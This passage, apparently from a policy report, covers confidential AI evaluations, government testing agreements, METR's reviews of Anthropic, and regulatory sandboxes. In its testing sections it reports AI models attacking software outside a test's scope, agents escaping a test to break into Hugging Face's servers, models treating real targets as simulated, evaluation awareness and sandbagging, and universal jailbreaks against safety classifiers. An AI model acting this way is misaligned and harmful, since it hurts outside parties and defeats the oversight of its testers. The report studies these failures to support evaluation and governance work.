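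Google DeepMind went further in 2026 by using a commercial model whose weights are secret, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with questions that MLCommons, an industry consortium, had never shown to any model. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

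OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could see neither the questions nor the model's answers. The technical report gives no scores, so it shows that the method can run but not how safe the model is.

The protection was also weaker than the design allows, which would have mattered to an evaluator that suspected Google of wanting to read its questions. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that the team could not rewrite in time, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code or check it all against the approved list. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not independently rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation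 report, and the machines were in Google's cloud.

The pilot was still an improvement on sending questions through an online interface, where they can leak through a server log that somebody forgot to delete. Getting them out of the enclave would probably have taken deliberate effort. That protection would not be enough for a government test based on classified intelligence. For such a test, the evaluator should at least insist on a different cloud company and verify the attestation itself.

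The US government is exploring the same approach. In March 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, model or test has to stay confidential. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), names no developer and gives no date for a first test.

### NIST's tests on blind data

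CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also trying out the role of neutral host. In July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which organisations supply private datasets and developers submit models to be tested on them. The developers never see the data, so they cannot train on it. Participation is voluntary, and NIST (2026) plans to expand the programme from three tests to hundreds in four phases.

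In the first tests, models interpret measurements from quantum devices, check whether software has correctly identified genetic variants, and spot public safety emergencies in video frames. In mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one unnamed example model. Its average error rate in the genetics test was 56%, slightly worse than random guessing. The programme was just starting, and one model is too few to show whether developers will take part.

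The two sides don't have to negotiate over each other's code, because both deal only with NIST, a neutral host. The scheme would also suit a hospital or laboratory that wants to compare several models on its own records. But it offers little to a developer with an unreleased frontier model, because NIST publishes every model's scores by name, which would alert competitors. NIST protects models and data as controlled unclassified information, according to its *AITE FAQ*. This US category covers sensitive material that isn't classified, so tests based on classified threats would need a different host.

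A government could adapt the idea by keeping the scores confidential and running the tests in secure enclaves on the host's machines, in a building that neither the developer nor the evaluator owns. The enclaves would prevent the host's staff from seeing the weights or the test questions.

### What sealed tests cannot yet do

Frontier models are too big for the enclaves in these pilots. The Gemini test ran on one graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would need 25 such chips just to store the weights. Trask and colleagues name larger clusters of sealed chips as their next step. Spreading a model over many chips creates a new risk, because the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model's design.

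Tests of hacking ability are also difficult to run in a sealed enclave, because the model needs computers to attack and the evaluator would have to simulate a network inside. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could halt the test if a model tampered with its surroundings, because the hashes would no longer match. But Duddu and colleagues explain that Intel's report covers the state of the software when the enclave starts. Detecting later tampering would require software that keeps taking measurements during the test, and a capable model might attack that software too.

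Secrecy can also make problems harder to fix. If a model in a double-blind test gives workable instructions for making a toxin, the developer does not see the question or the answer. The evaluator could write new examples of the same failure for the developer and keep the original questions for the next test.

Free inspection of the model's internals is the hardest thing to offer. Evaluators sometimes want to measure the activity inside a model as it answers, or change that activity and see what happens. This might show, for instance, that a model recognises a dangerous question and is deliberately giving a poor answer. Such work needs much closer access than a question-and-answer test. Some evaluators build working relationships with developers. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work of this kind with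 Anthropic and OpenAI, but a regulator cannot count on every developer's goodwill.

In an enclave, the evaluator has to wait for the developer to approve its code before running it. Researchers who study a model's internals usually decide what to measure next after seeing the last result, so a single investigation could require dozens of approvals. The developer has good reason to check the code each time, because detailed measurements can reveal how it built the model.

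The 2024 pilot team suggested a method called deferred execution. The evaluator writes a request, such as recording the activity in the middle of the model as it reads a certain question, and the enclave carries it out without showing the evaluator the model's design. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still list this as future work. In the meantime, a developer could approve common measurements in advance, with a limit on how much data each one returns. The evaluator could combine these freely during the test but would need further approval for any other measurement.

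## Running confidential tests of frontier models

The pilots with sealed hardware used small models, and most confidential testing of frontier models still relies on agreements between people. As far as is publicly known, no frontier AI developer has put an unreleased frontier model through a statutory sandbox. No frontier developer joined Spain's pilot, the AI Office's sandbox has no start date, and in July 2026 the British government was still seeking the legal powers for its Growth Lab. Practical experience with confidential testing comes from voluntary arrangements, in which developers let government testers or private evaluators examine a model, or documents about it, on privately agreed terms.

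### Government testing agreements

Two government bodies regularly test frontier models: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the large developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

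CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the Trump administration's policies. The new agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Removing them matters because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who stole the weights or bypassed the filters.

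These agreements offer no regulatory relief, but neither body can fine a developer, so a company has less reason to fear that a frank answer will lead to a penalty. Testing is less separate from enforcement in the United States, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which used export controls against two Anthropic models a month after the new agreements.

### What the government testers found

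In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed accounts of some of that year's tests. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's briefing by Whittaker, summarises them. The testers had access to pre-release models, internal documents, non-public tools and details of the safeguards. They could also see in real time how the classifiers, which are filters for dangerous requests and answers, responded to an attack.

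AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Among other flaws, they found universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic changed the design of the system as well as individual filters. CAISI also found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, would have let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI released fixes within one business day.

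AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. For this work, OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" versions of the models, which lack the usual refusals. It also shared the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger.

The quick repairs suggest that developers also benefit from giving testers deep access, so a company that does not need regulatory relief still has some reason to take part. However, the companies wrote these accounts themselves, and readers cannot tell whether the testers also found problems that have not been fixed.

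In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulated cybersecurity test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run before the model's release and with its cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of its runs, the model completed attacks on software outside the scope of the test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. AISI's main reservation was that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

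A December result shows both the value and the limits of early access. A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of tokens, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI had expected the test to last several months. The Prime Minister saw the findings before publication, and the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences at once.

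This is roughly what horizon scanning should achieve, except that the public warning came two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The company said the released version had stricter safeguards than the one AISI tested, which reduces the danger from ordinary users, but hospitals and businesses still had no public notice before the launch. An agreement could avoid this by letting the tester issue general security advice before release, without naming the model.

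### How much access is enough

Testers and developers have no agreed standard for how much access a test needs. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, brought together about 40 people from AI developers, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity and policy to discuss one. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that practice is fragmented, depends largely on private companies, and lacks a shared definition of access or risk.

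The group thought that testing models through an online interface was no longer adequate, though evaluators once considered it sufficient. One reason is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. To detect this, testers may need access to the model's internal representations or its raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem.

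The table sets out what different kinds of access can establish.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The product, through an online interface | What users can get it to do, and how well its safeguards resist attack | What the model could do without safeguards |
| A model without safeguards | The least that the model is capable of | Whether it recognised the test or underperformed |
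| Its chain of thought and internal activity | Whether there are signs of recognition or deliberate underperformance | Anything the model did not write down or the tester cannot interpret |
| Details of the safeguards and their live signals | Why an attack succeeded, and whether a repair works | How staff respond to alarms in daily use |
| Internal documents and written answers | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims about safety | Whether the documents are accurate and complete |
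| Employee-like access to data, code and staff | Whether the company does what its documents describe | Anything the tester has no time to examine |

A tester does not have to work through these kinds of access in order. AISI had most of the first four in its 2025 work on OpenAI's safeguards, while a reviewer who sees only internal documents may never use the model. The choice of access should depend on the question. A health ministry that wants to know whether a model gives dangerous dosage advice can probably use the online interface, but checking a company's claim that it would notice its own models misbehaving requires access inside the company.

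More access also creates more risk. RUSI's group drew up a matrix that rates dangers such as stolen login details, leaked commercial information and malicious misuse as low, medium or high for different levels of access. The group paired these dangers with precautions, including controlled test environments and dividing duties so that no single person can do everything. A sandbox authority could use a similar matrix as a starting point for its access list, though the ratings are expert judgements rather than measured rates of leaks.

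### What confidential evidence added to METR's review

The best public example of a review based on confidential documents comes from METR, an American non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely as of July. Misalignment means a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. The public version includes a long appendix on how the company monitors the models its own staff use, but Anthropic removed some material from the report.

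In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's internal version for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

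Confidential examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have reached the same overall conclusion as METR while trusting the monitoring too much. That error would become serious once models were too capable for the company to rely on their limitations.

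Anthropic may have withheld the examples for safety reasons rather than to hide its failures. A detailed account of something the monitoring missed could help an intruder, or a future model trained on the text, avoid detection. But a company also has reason to withhold embarrassing examples, and outsiders cannot tell whether an example was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

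### What outsiders can check

Readers can check whether METR's conclusions follow from its stated reasons and compare them with other evidence, such as AISI's tests of the same company's models. But without access to the withheld examples, they cannot judge whether those examples are typical or whether the reviewers gave them the right weight.

METR could not check everything either. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so if the company had omitted a serious failure, the reviewers would have had little chance of finding it.

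Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its comments led only to minor changes and none in their conclusions. This is reassuring about the published text but less so about reviews in general, because outsiders may never hear of one that a company has vetoed.

In November METR published a much deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff had extensive access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw data on training runs, test results for internal models and forecasts for future ones, and interviewed Anthropic staff, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text. A government horizon scanner would want almost exactly this material.

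According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it looked as if they had.

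The public saw much less of the evidence this time. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

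So the more thorough investigation was also harder to verify, probably in part because the investigators had seen more that was worth redacting. A second evaluator with the same access could help by letting the public see whether two groups drew the same conclusions from evidence that neither could publish.

External review can improve a company's work even when little evidence becomes public. In May 2026, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report did not support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for them.

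Preparing for a review can also reveal incidents that a developer has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While collecting records for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity.

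### Protecting people outside the test

Those four cases happened because an evaluation partner had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. In a separate incident at AISI in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure its abilities.

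During the test, a model took unauthorised action against a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the evaluation. AISI ran the same challenge 122 times with several models, and a model targeted real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, according to figures quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. The actions caused no real-world harm. AISI detected the problem on 28 July and reported it publicly a week later.

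AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and AISI has since strengthened its security, sandboxing and monitoring. Most protections for confidential tests are designed to keep secrets inside, but a workspace that does this well can still let a model send something harmful out. A test plan should therefore also protect people outside the test. It should block all outside connections by default, list any exceptions, and give someone the authority and the technical means to stop a run.

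A closed simulation is safer, but a model may recognise that it is in one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the July incident in simulations and found that the model's reasoning often described its targets as simulated and gave invalid justifications for this belief. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other developers. It recommends that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the setting is simulated. If the team is right, moving dangerous tests offline weakens the evidence less than testers might fear.

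The plan should also settle who tells affected outsiders, and how soon. If a confidentiality clause required the developer's consent to disclosure, a software maintainer could be unaware of an attack for weeks. The plan should address liability too, because it seems unfair for the developer alone to be liable, as a company in an EU sandbox might be, when a government body runs the test and has asked for the safeguards to be removed.

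### The dismissals at OpenAI

A confidential review also depends on employees who can talk to the reviewers without risking their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason.

The dispute followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

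Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter, the three dismissed researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also feared that the dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from speaking openly.

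OpenAI said an investigation found clear violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered, and said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company added that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with external assessors. It gave no specifics, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

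An outsider cannot tell which of the two accounts is right. An employer can have good reason to dismiss someone who gives away secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator, and may be unable to describe those secrets in public. But a company that wanted to punish a difficult employee would probably also cite "mishandling sensitive information".

Whoever is right, staff at any developer who deal with evaluators now have reason to be cautious. A written review agreement would protect both sides. It could list the kinds of information staff may share, name someone to answer doubtful questions within a day, and protect anyone who follows that person's advice. If the company later alleged a breach, a neutral person with access to the confidential details could examine it. The law offers limited help, because California's protection for employees who report a danger to the authorities was not written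 for conversations with a private organisation such as METR.

### Choosing the terms of a test

The terms of recent reviews vary widely, even when METR is the evaluator each time.

| Review | Access | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Three weeks | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
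| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | A relatively light review | Full review; Anthropic could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Eleven weeks | Overall conclusions; Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and METR could disclose that it had |

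METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These precautions address AI companies' stated fear that evaluators might take proprietary information to competitors. They also let the company see whom the evaluators talked to, so an evaluator who expects to hear criticism from staff should ask for some private interviews.

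The time available limits what a tester can rule out. If a harmful behaviour does not appear in any of *n* independent runs, the tester can be about 95% confident only that its true rate is below:

3 ÷ *n*

After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be almost 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 clean runs. If AISI had seen only ten of the 122 runs in its July test, chosen at random, it would have had about a 40% chance of missing the behaviour. Long agent tasks can take hours each, so a tester with a week may have to choose between trying many scenarios and repeating a few often enough to find rare failures. The formula also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and extra runs cannot correct for evaluation awareness.

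Evaluators' independence is harder to measure. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to expand outside access too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

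METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is evidence that these ties have not silenced it, though they could still influence what it investigates. The objection about staff numbers is stronger. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that the six people METR is embedding cannot audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR also lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers. Government testers have more public authority, but AISI too depends on voluntary access. A government that wants AI companies to invest may also be reluctant to offend them.

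A regulator could combine the two by requiring the access by law, choosing the evaluator itself and paying it from a levy on all frontier developers. The developer could then object to a person with a conflict of interest, but could not end a review because it disliked the findings.

The tester should settle the minimum it can publish before seeing anything confidential, while neither side knows whether the results will be embarrassing. METR's November terms are a reasonable minimum, since they allowed it to publish its overall conclusions and say whether redactions had removed important evidence. Under such terms the public can be left unable to check the conclusions, but a regulator with a secure reading room does not have to accept the same limits. OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood while the public got only a summary, and an agreement could entitle the supervising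 authority to read the full report.

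## Judging whether a sandbox has worked

Whether a confidential test justified giving outsiders access to a developer's secrets depends on the sandbox's purpose. An authority may want a sandbox to help firms, protect the public, teach its own staff or give early warning of new capabilities, and the sandbox can succeed at one of these while failing at the others. Most published evaluations measure how much sandboxes help firms, but a sandbox for frontier developers would exist mainly to give early warning.

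### Evidence for four different aims

The easiest result to measure is how much a sandbox helps firms. An evaluator can compare participants with similar firms outside the sandbox on how quickly they reached the market, how much money they raised and how many survived.

To find out whether a sandbox protects the public, the evaluator has to track losses, injuries and complaints among customers during the test and for some time after it. A test with no reported harm is weak evidence of safety, because if a fault harms one user in 5,000, a trial with 500 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

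Officials nearly always say they learned a lot from a sandbox. Stronger evidence would be a decision they changed because of a test, along with a note written before the test saying what they expected to do. Judging whether the sandbox gave early warning requires knowing when officials learned of a capability, when the public could use it, and what anyone did in between.

The aims can also conflict. A lender might attract investors because the sandbox waived a rule that protected borrowers. If a test reveals a danger and delays a launch, the company loses money but the public and the regulator benefit.

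### What the finance studies found

The best-known study of a sandbox's effects is *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), which examines the one run by the British FCA. It uses a commercial database of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019, by which time the FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups. The study excludes large companies and firms with incomplete records, and analyses the remaining 56.

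Cornelli and colleagues compared firms already in the FCA's sandbox with firms admitted later, since both had passed the same selection. A simple comparison with firms outside the sandbox would have been misleading, because the FCA picks firms with promising ideas and investors would probably have given those firms more money anyway. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital over two years. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half of the 6.1% average. The team also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 outside firms of similar age, location and industry, and found almost the same effect.

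The 15% figure is less exact than it looks. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters studied. Zero has no logarithm, so the team added one to every amount before taking logs, which makes the percentage depend partly on the unit of money used. Other methods of handling the zeros gave similar results, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure. The study also reports a gain of $700,000, which is 15% of the average deal, but a few very large deals pull that average up.

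Investors seem to have treated admission partly as a sign of quality. The effect on funding appeared soon after entry and faded within about two years. It was stronger for small and young firms, about which investors know least, and entry brought in more first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that the FCA's advice also had some value. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely than comparable firms to stay in business and patented substantially more.

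*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) presents evidence that the British sandbox benefited the wider industry as well as the participating firms. This counts against critics' worry that an authority which chooses participants simply moves investment away from the firms it rejects.

Neither kind of benefit is much evidence of safety. Investors want to know whether a product will make money, and a hidden charge may make a loan more profitable. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge how sandboxes affected consumers or financial stability.

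Their method would not work for frontier AI either. Frontier developers can already raise billions without a regulator's stamp of approval, and there are too few of them to form a comparison group. An authority with several dozen suitable applicants could select some by lottery and compare those admitted with those turned away, but an authority with six frontier developers can only trace what happened in each case.

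### Do regulators learn from sandboxes?

The legal scholar Hilary Allen doubts that regulators learn much from sandboxes. Her article *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025), in the Georgetown Journal of International Law, reviews ten years of financial sandboxes and finds little hard evidence that they have improved public welfare.

She argues that what officials learn from a sandbox may be wrong for the rest of the industry because of which firms take part. Firms that designed their products to comply with existing law do not need a sandbox, and firms that claim the law does not apply to them have no reason to enter one. Officials see only some of the remaining firms, which they often choose without clear criteria.

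Allen also expects regulatory capture, in which officials come to put the industry's interests before the public's. Even without corruption, officials who get most of their information from one company may gradually adopt its view, especially if they lack the technical knowledge to question it. A sandbox makes this more likely because the authority has chosen the company and wants its choice to look good. Officials who have become "cheerleaders" for a participant may be reluctant to tell other regulators what went wrong.

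Allen's best example comes from Doug Sarro's research on cryptocurrency trading platforms in Canada. When their time in the sandbox ran out, the platforms still could not comply with securities law. The regulators could either shut down businesses with many customers or make the exemptions permanent, and they made them permanent. Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already caused public harm. This is poor evidence that the regulators were learning, though cryptocurrency platforms may be an extreme case because much of their business depended on avoiding the ordinary rules.

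Some evidence supports the other side. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* describes a survey in which half of the regulators said they had changed rules in connection with sandbox tests "and similar initiatives", on subjects such as crowdfunding and cloud computing. The survey relies on what regulators said about themselves, and it doesn't separate sandboxes from the other initiatives. But it makes it hard to believe that sandboxes teach regulators nothing. Supporters also argue that officials can set better requirements after watching an AI system in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

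Allen's most persuasive point is that regulators can learn about a technology without relaxing any rules, for instance through informal contact with companies. Singapore's assurance sandbox and the voluntary tests of frontier models offer no waivers, yet AI safety testers have learned a good deal from the voluntary tests. Her objection is therefore a stronger argument against waivers than against supervised testing.

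Her point about unrepresentative participants applies differently to frontier AI. A regulator writing a rule for 500 lenders needs to know what a typical lender does, but a regulator seeking early warning about frontier AI needs to know what the most advanced model can do, which a single developer may be able to show. The sample is misleading mainly when the leading developer does not take part, because officials may then assume that the best model they have seen is the best one that exists.

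Regulatory capture is probably a greater danger with frontier developers than with small financial firms. There are few frontier developers to learn from, they employ many of the experts, and a regulator that offends one of them may lose its access. A regulator can reduce the danger by paying for outside reviewers who disagree with the industry and by publishing its reasons for extending a test.

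### The cost in staff and money

A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate on inclusive finance, which Allen quotes, found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had "significantly underestimated" the resources needed to develop and run a sandbox. Most of those resources go to giving each participant individual attention, which also seems to be what participants value most. The same report concluded that regulators could answer most of the legal questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test.

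Coordination between countries adds to the cost of a sandbox. In 2020, an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products across borders. Twenty-three regulators took part and the network received 38 applications, but only nine firms passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to operate. Arizona's single-state financial sandbox had one current participant and 13 former ones after about five years.

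Testing a frontier model would need staff who are harder to find than those who test a payments app. An authority should therefore compare its sandbox with whichever alternative could answer the same question using the least staff time. If a developer wants to know whether a disclosure rule covers its assistant, a meeting is enough, and the testers' time is better used examining what the model can do.

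### Few EU sandboxes to judge

The EU has had too few sandboxes so far to judge whether they work. In August 2025, five member states besides Spain were setting one up, four had announced plans to and 16 had announced nothing, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin reports. In May 2026, The Regulatory Review still counted one in operation among the 27 member states.

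The number of open sandboxes is a poor measure of their quality. Spain's pilot has since finished, so the number could fall even though the pilot produced useful guides. The pilot began with 12 systems, but its final report covers 11. An evaluator would want to know what happened to the other one, because a company that drops out may have met the hardest problem.

More sandboxes may not attract many companies. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies three reasons companies might stay away: they may worry about confidentiality, the authority cannot relax the Act's rules for them, and completing a sandbox does not give their product a presumption of compliance. A company can instead follow official technical standards and go straight to the conformity assessment that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

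The demand for places in Spain's pilot suggests that companies do want help while the law is new and the standards are unfinished. Their interest may fade once the standards are finished. Ahern's argument is stronger for frontier developers, which can afford their own lawyers and have more secrets to protect.

Ahern also warns that national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently, and that companies may then shop around for the most convenient one. Judging sandboxes by the number of participants could therefore rank the most lenient authority highest. An evaluator could check for differences in interpretation by giving several authorities the same invented product and comparing their advice.

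### Tracing what regulators learn with MARLA

A good test benefits the wider system only if its lessons are shared beyond one office. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) offers a way to trace those lessons under the AI Act. The name stands for five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt.

Suppose a company is testing a medical assistant. In the mapping stage, lawyers and engineers turn a legal duty, such as accuracy, into something they can test. They then run the test and report the result in a form others can compare. In the learning stage, authorities combine results from many cases, and in the last stage they adapt guidance, standards or the law. The cycle runs at three levels: the company, the national authority and the EU institutions.

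Buscemi and colleagues emphasise that each of the first three stages produces lessons separate from whether the product passed. Mapping might show that two laws conflict. Assessment might show that nobody has a good test for a particular duty, and reporting might show that the standard form omits something another country needs. These lessons are easy to lose because the company only needs the final result.

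The framework is most useful for finding out why nothing has changed. If tests in three national sandboxes show that doctors ignore an AI assistant's warnings, but EU guidance stays the same, an evaluator can check each stage in turn. One authority may never have recorded the finding, the three may have measured it so differently that nobody noticed the pattern, or the Commission may have received all three reports without acting on them.

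MARLA also discusses Allen's criticism. Buscemi and colleagues conclude from her review that authorities should set their aims beforehand, keep negative results, report evidence in comparable forms and have a way for findings to change the rules. They accept that their framework does not settle which test and threshold satisfy a vague legal duty.

Each cycle, like a sandbox plan, begins with a legal requirement, so a capability that no law covers has no obvious place in it. An authority overseeing frontier models could also let a cycle begin with an unexpected test result. The first task would then be to find out which laws, if any, apply.

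### Utah's sandbox

Changes have followed Utah's sandbox, but it is hard to say what caused them. The state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 through SB 149. The office can agree to adjust or waive a state rule for one company and one product, but the agency that regulates the industry must also sign the agreement. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, each agreement must state who can use the product, which rule changes, what safeguards apply, and what the company must tell its users and the state. A test can last 12 months, with up to two extensions of the same length. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue.

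#### From a school chatbot to prescriptions

The first participant was ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenage students. Under its December 2024 agreement, the company had 30 days to correct the problem if the chatbot strayed into conversations that legally require a therapist's licence, according to Digital Policy Alert. Utah Business (2026) reports that the company now works with school districts in five states. A second agreement, with Dentacor, covered help in diagnosing dental conditions, according to Mondaq's *Utah Approves AI For Prescription Refill Process*.

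The third, with Doctronic, caused a public dispute. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, none of them controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second phase, a physician checks soon afterwards, and in the third phase, a physician checks only a random sample.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that nobody had consulted the board before the launch, and some were concerned about particular drugs on the list, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and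 invited the board to examine the data with officials.

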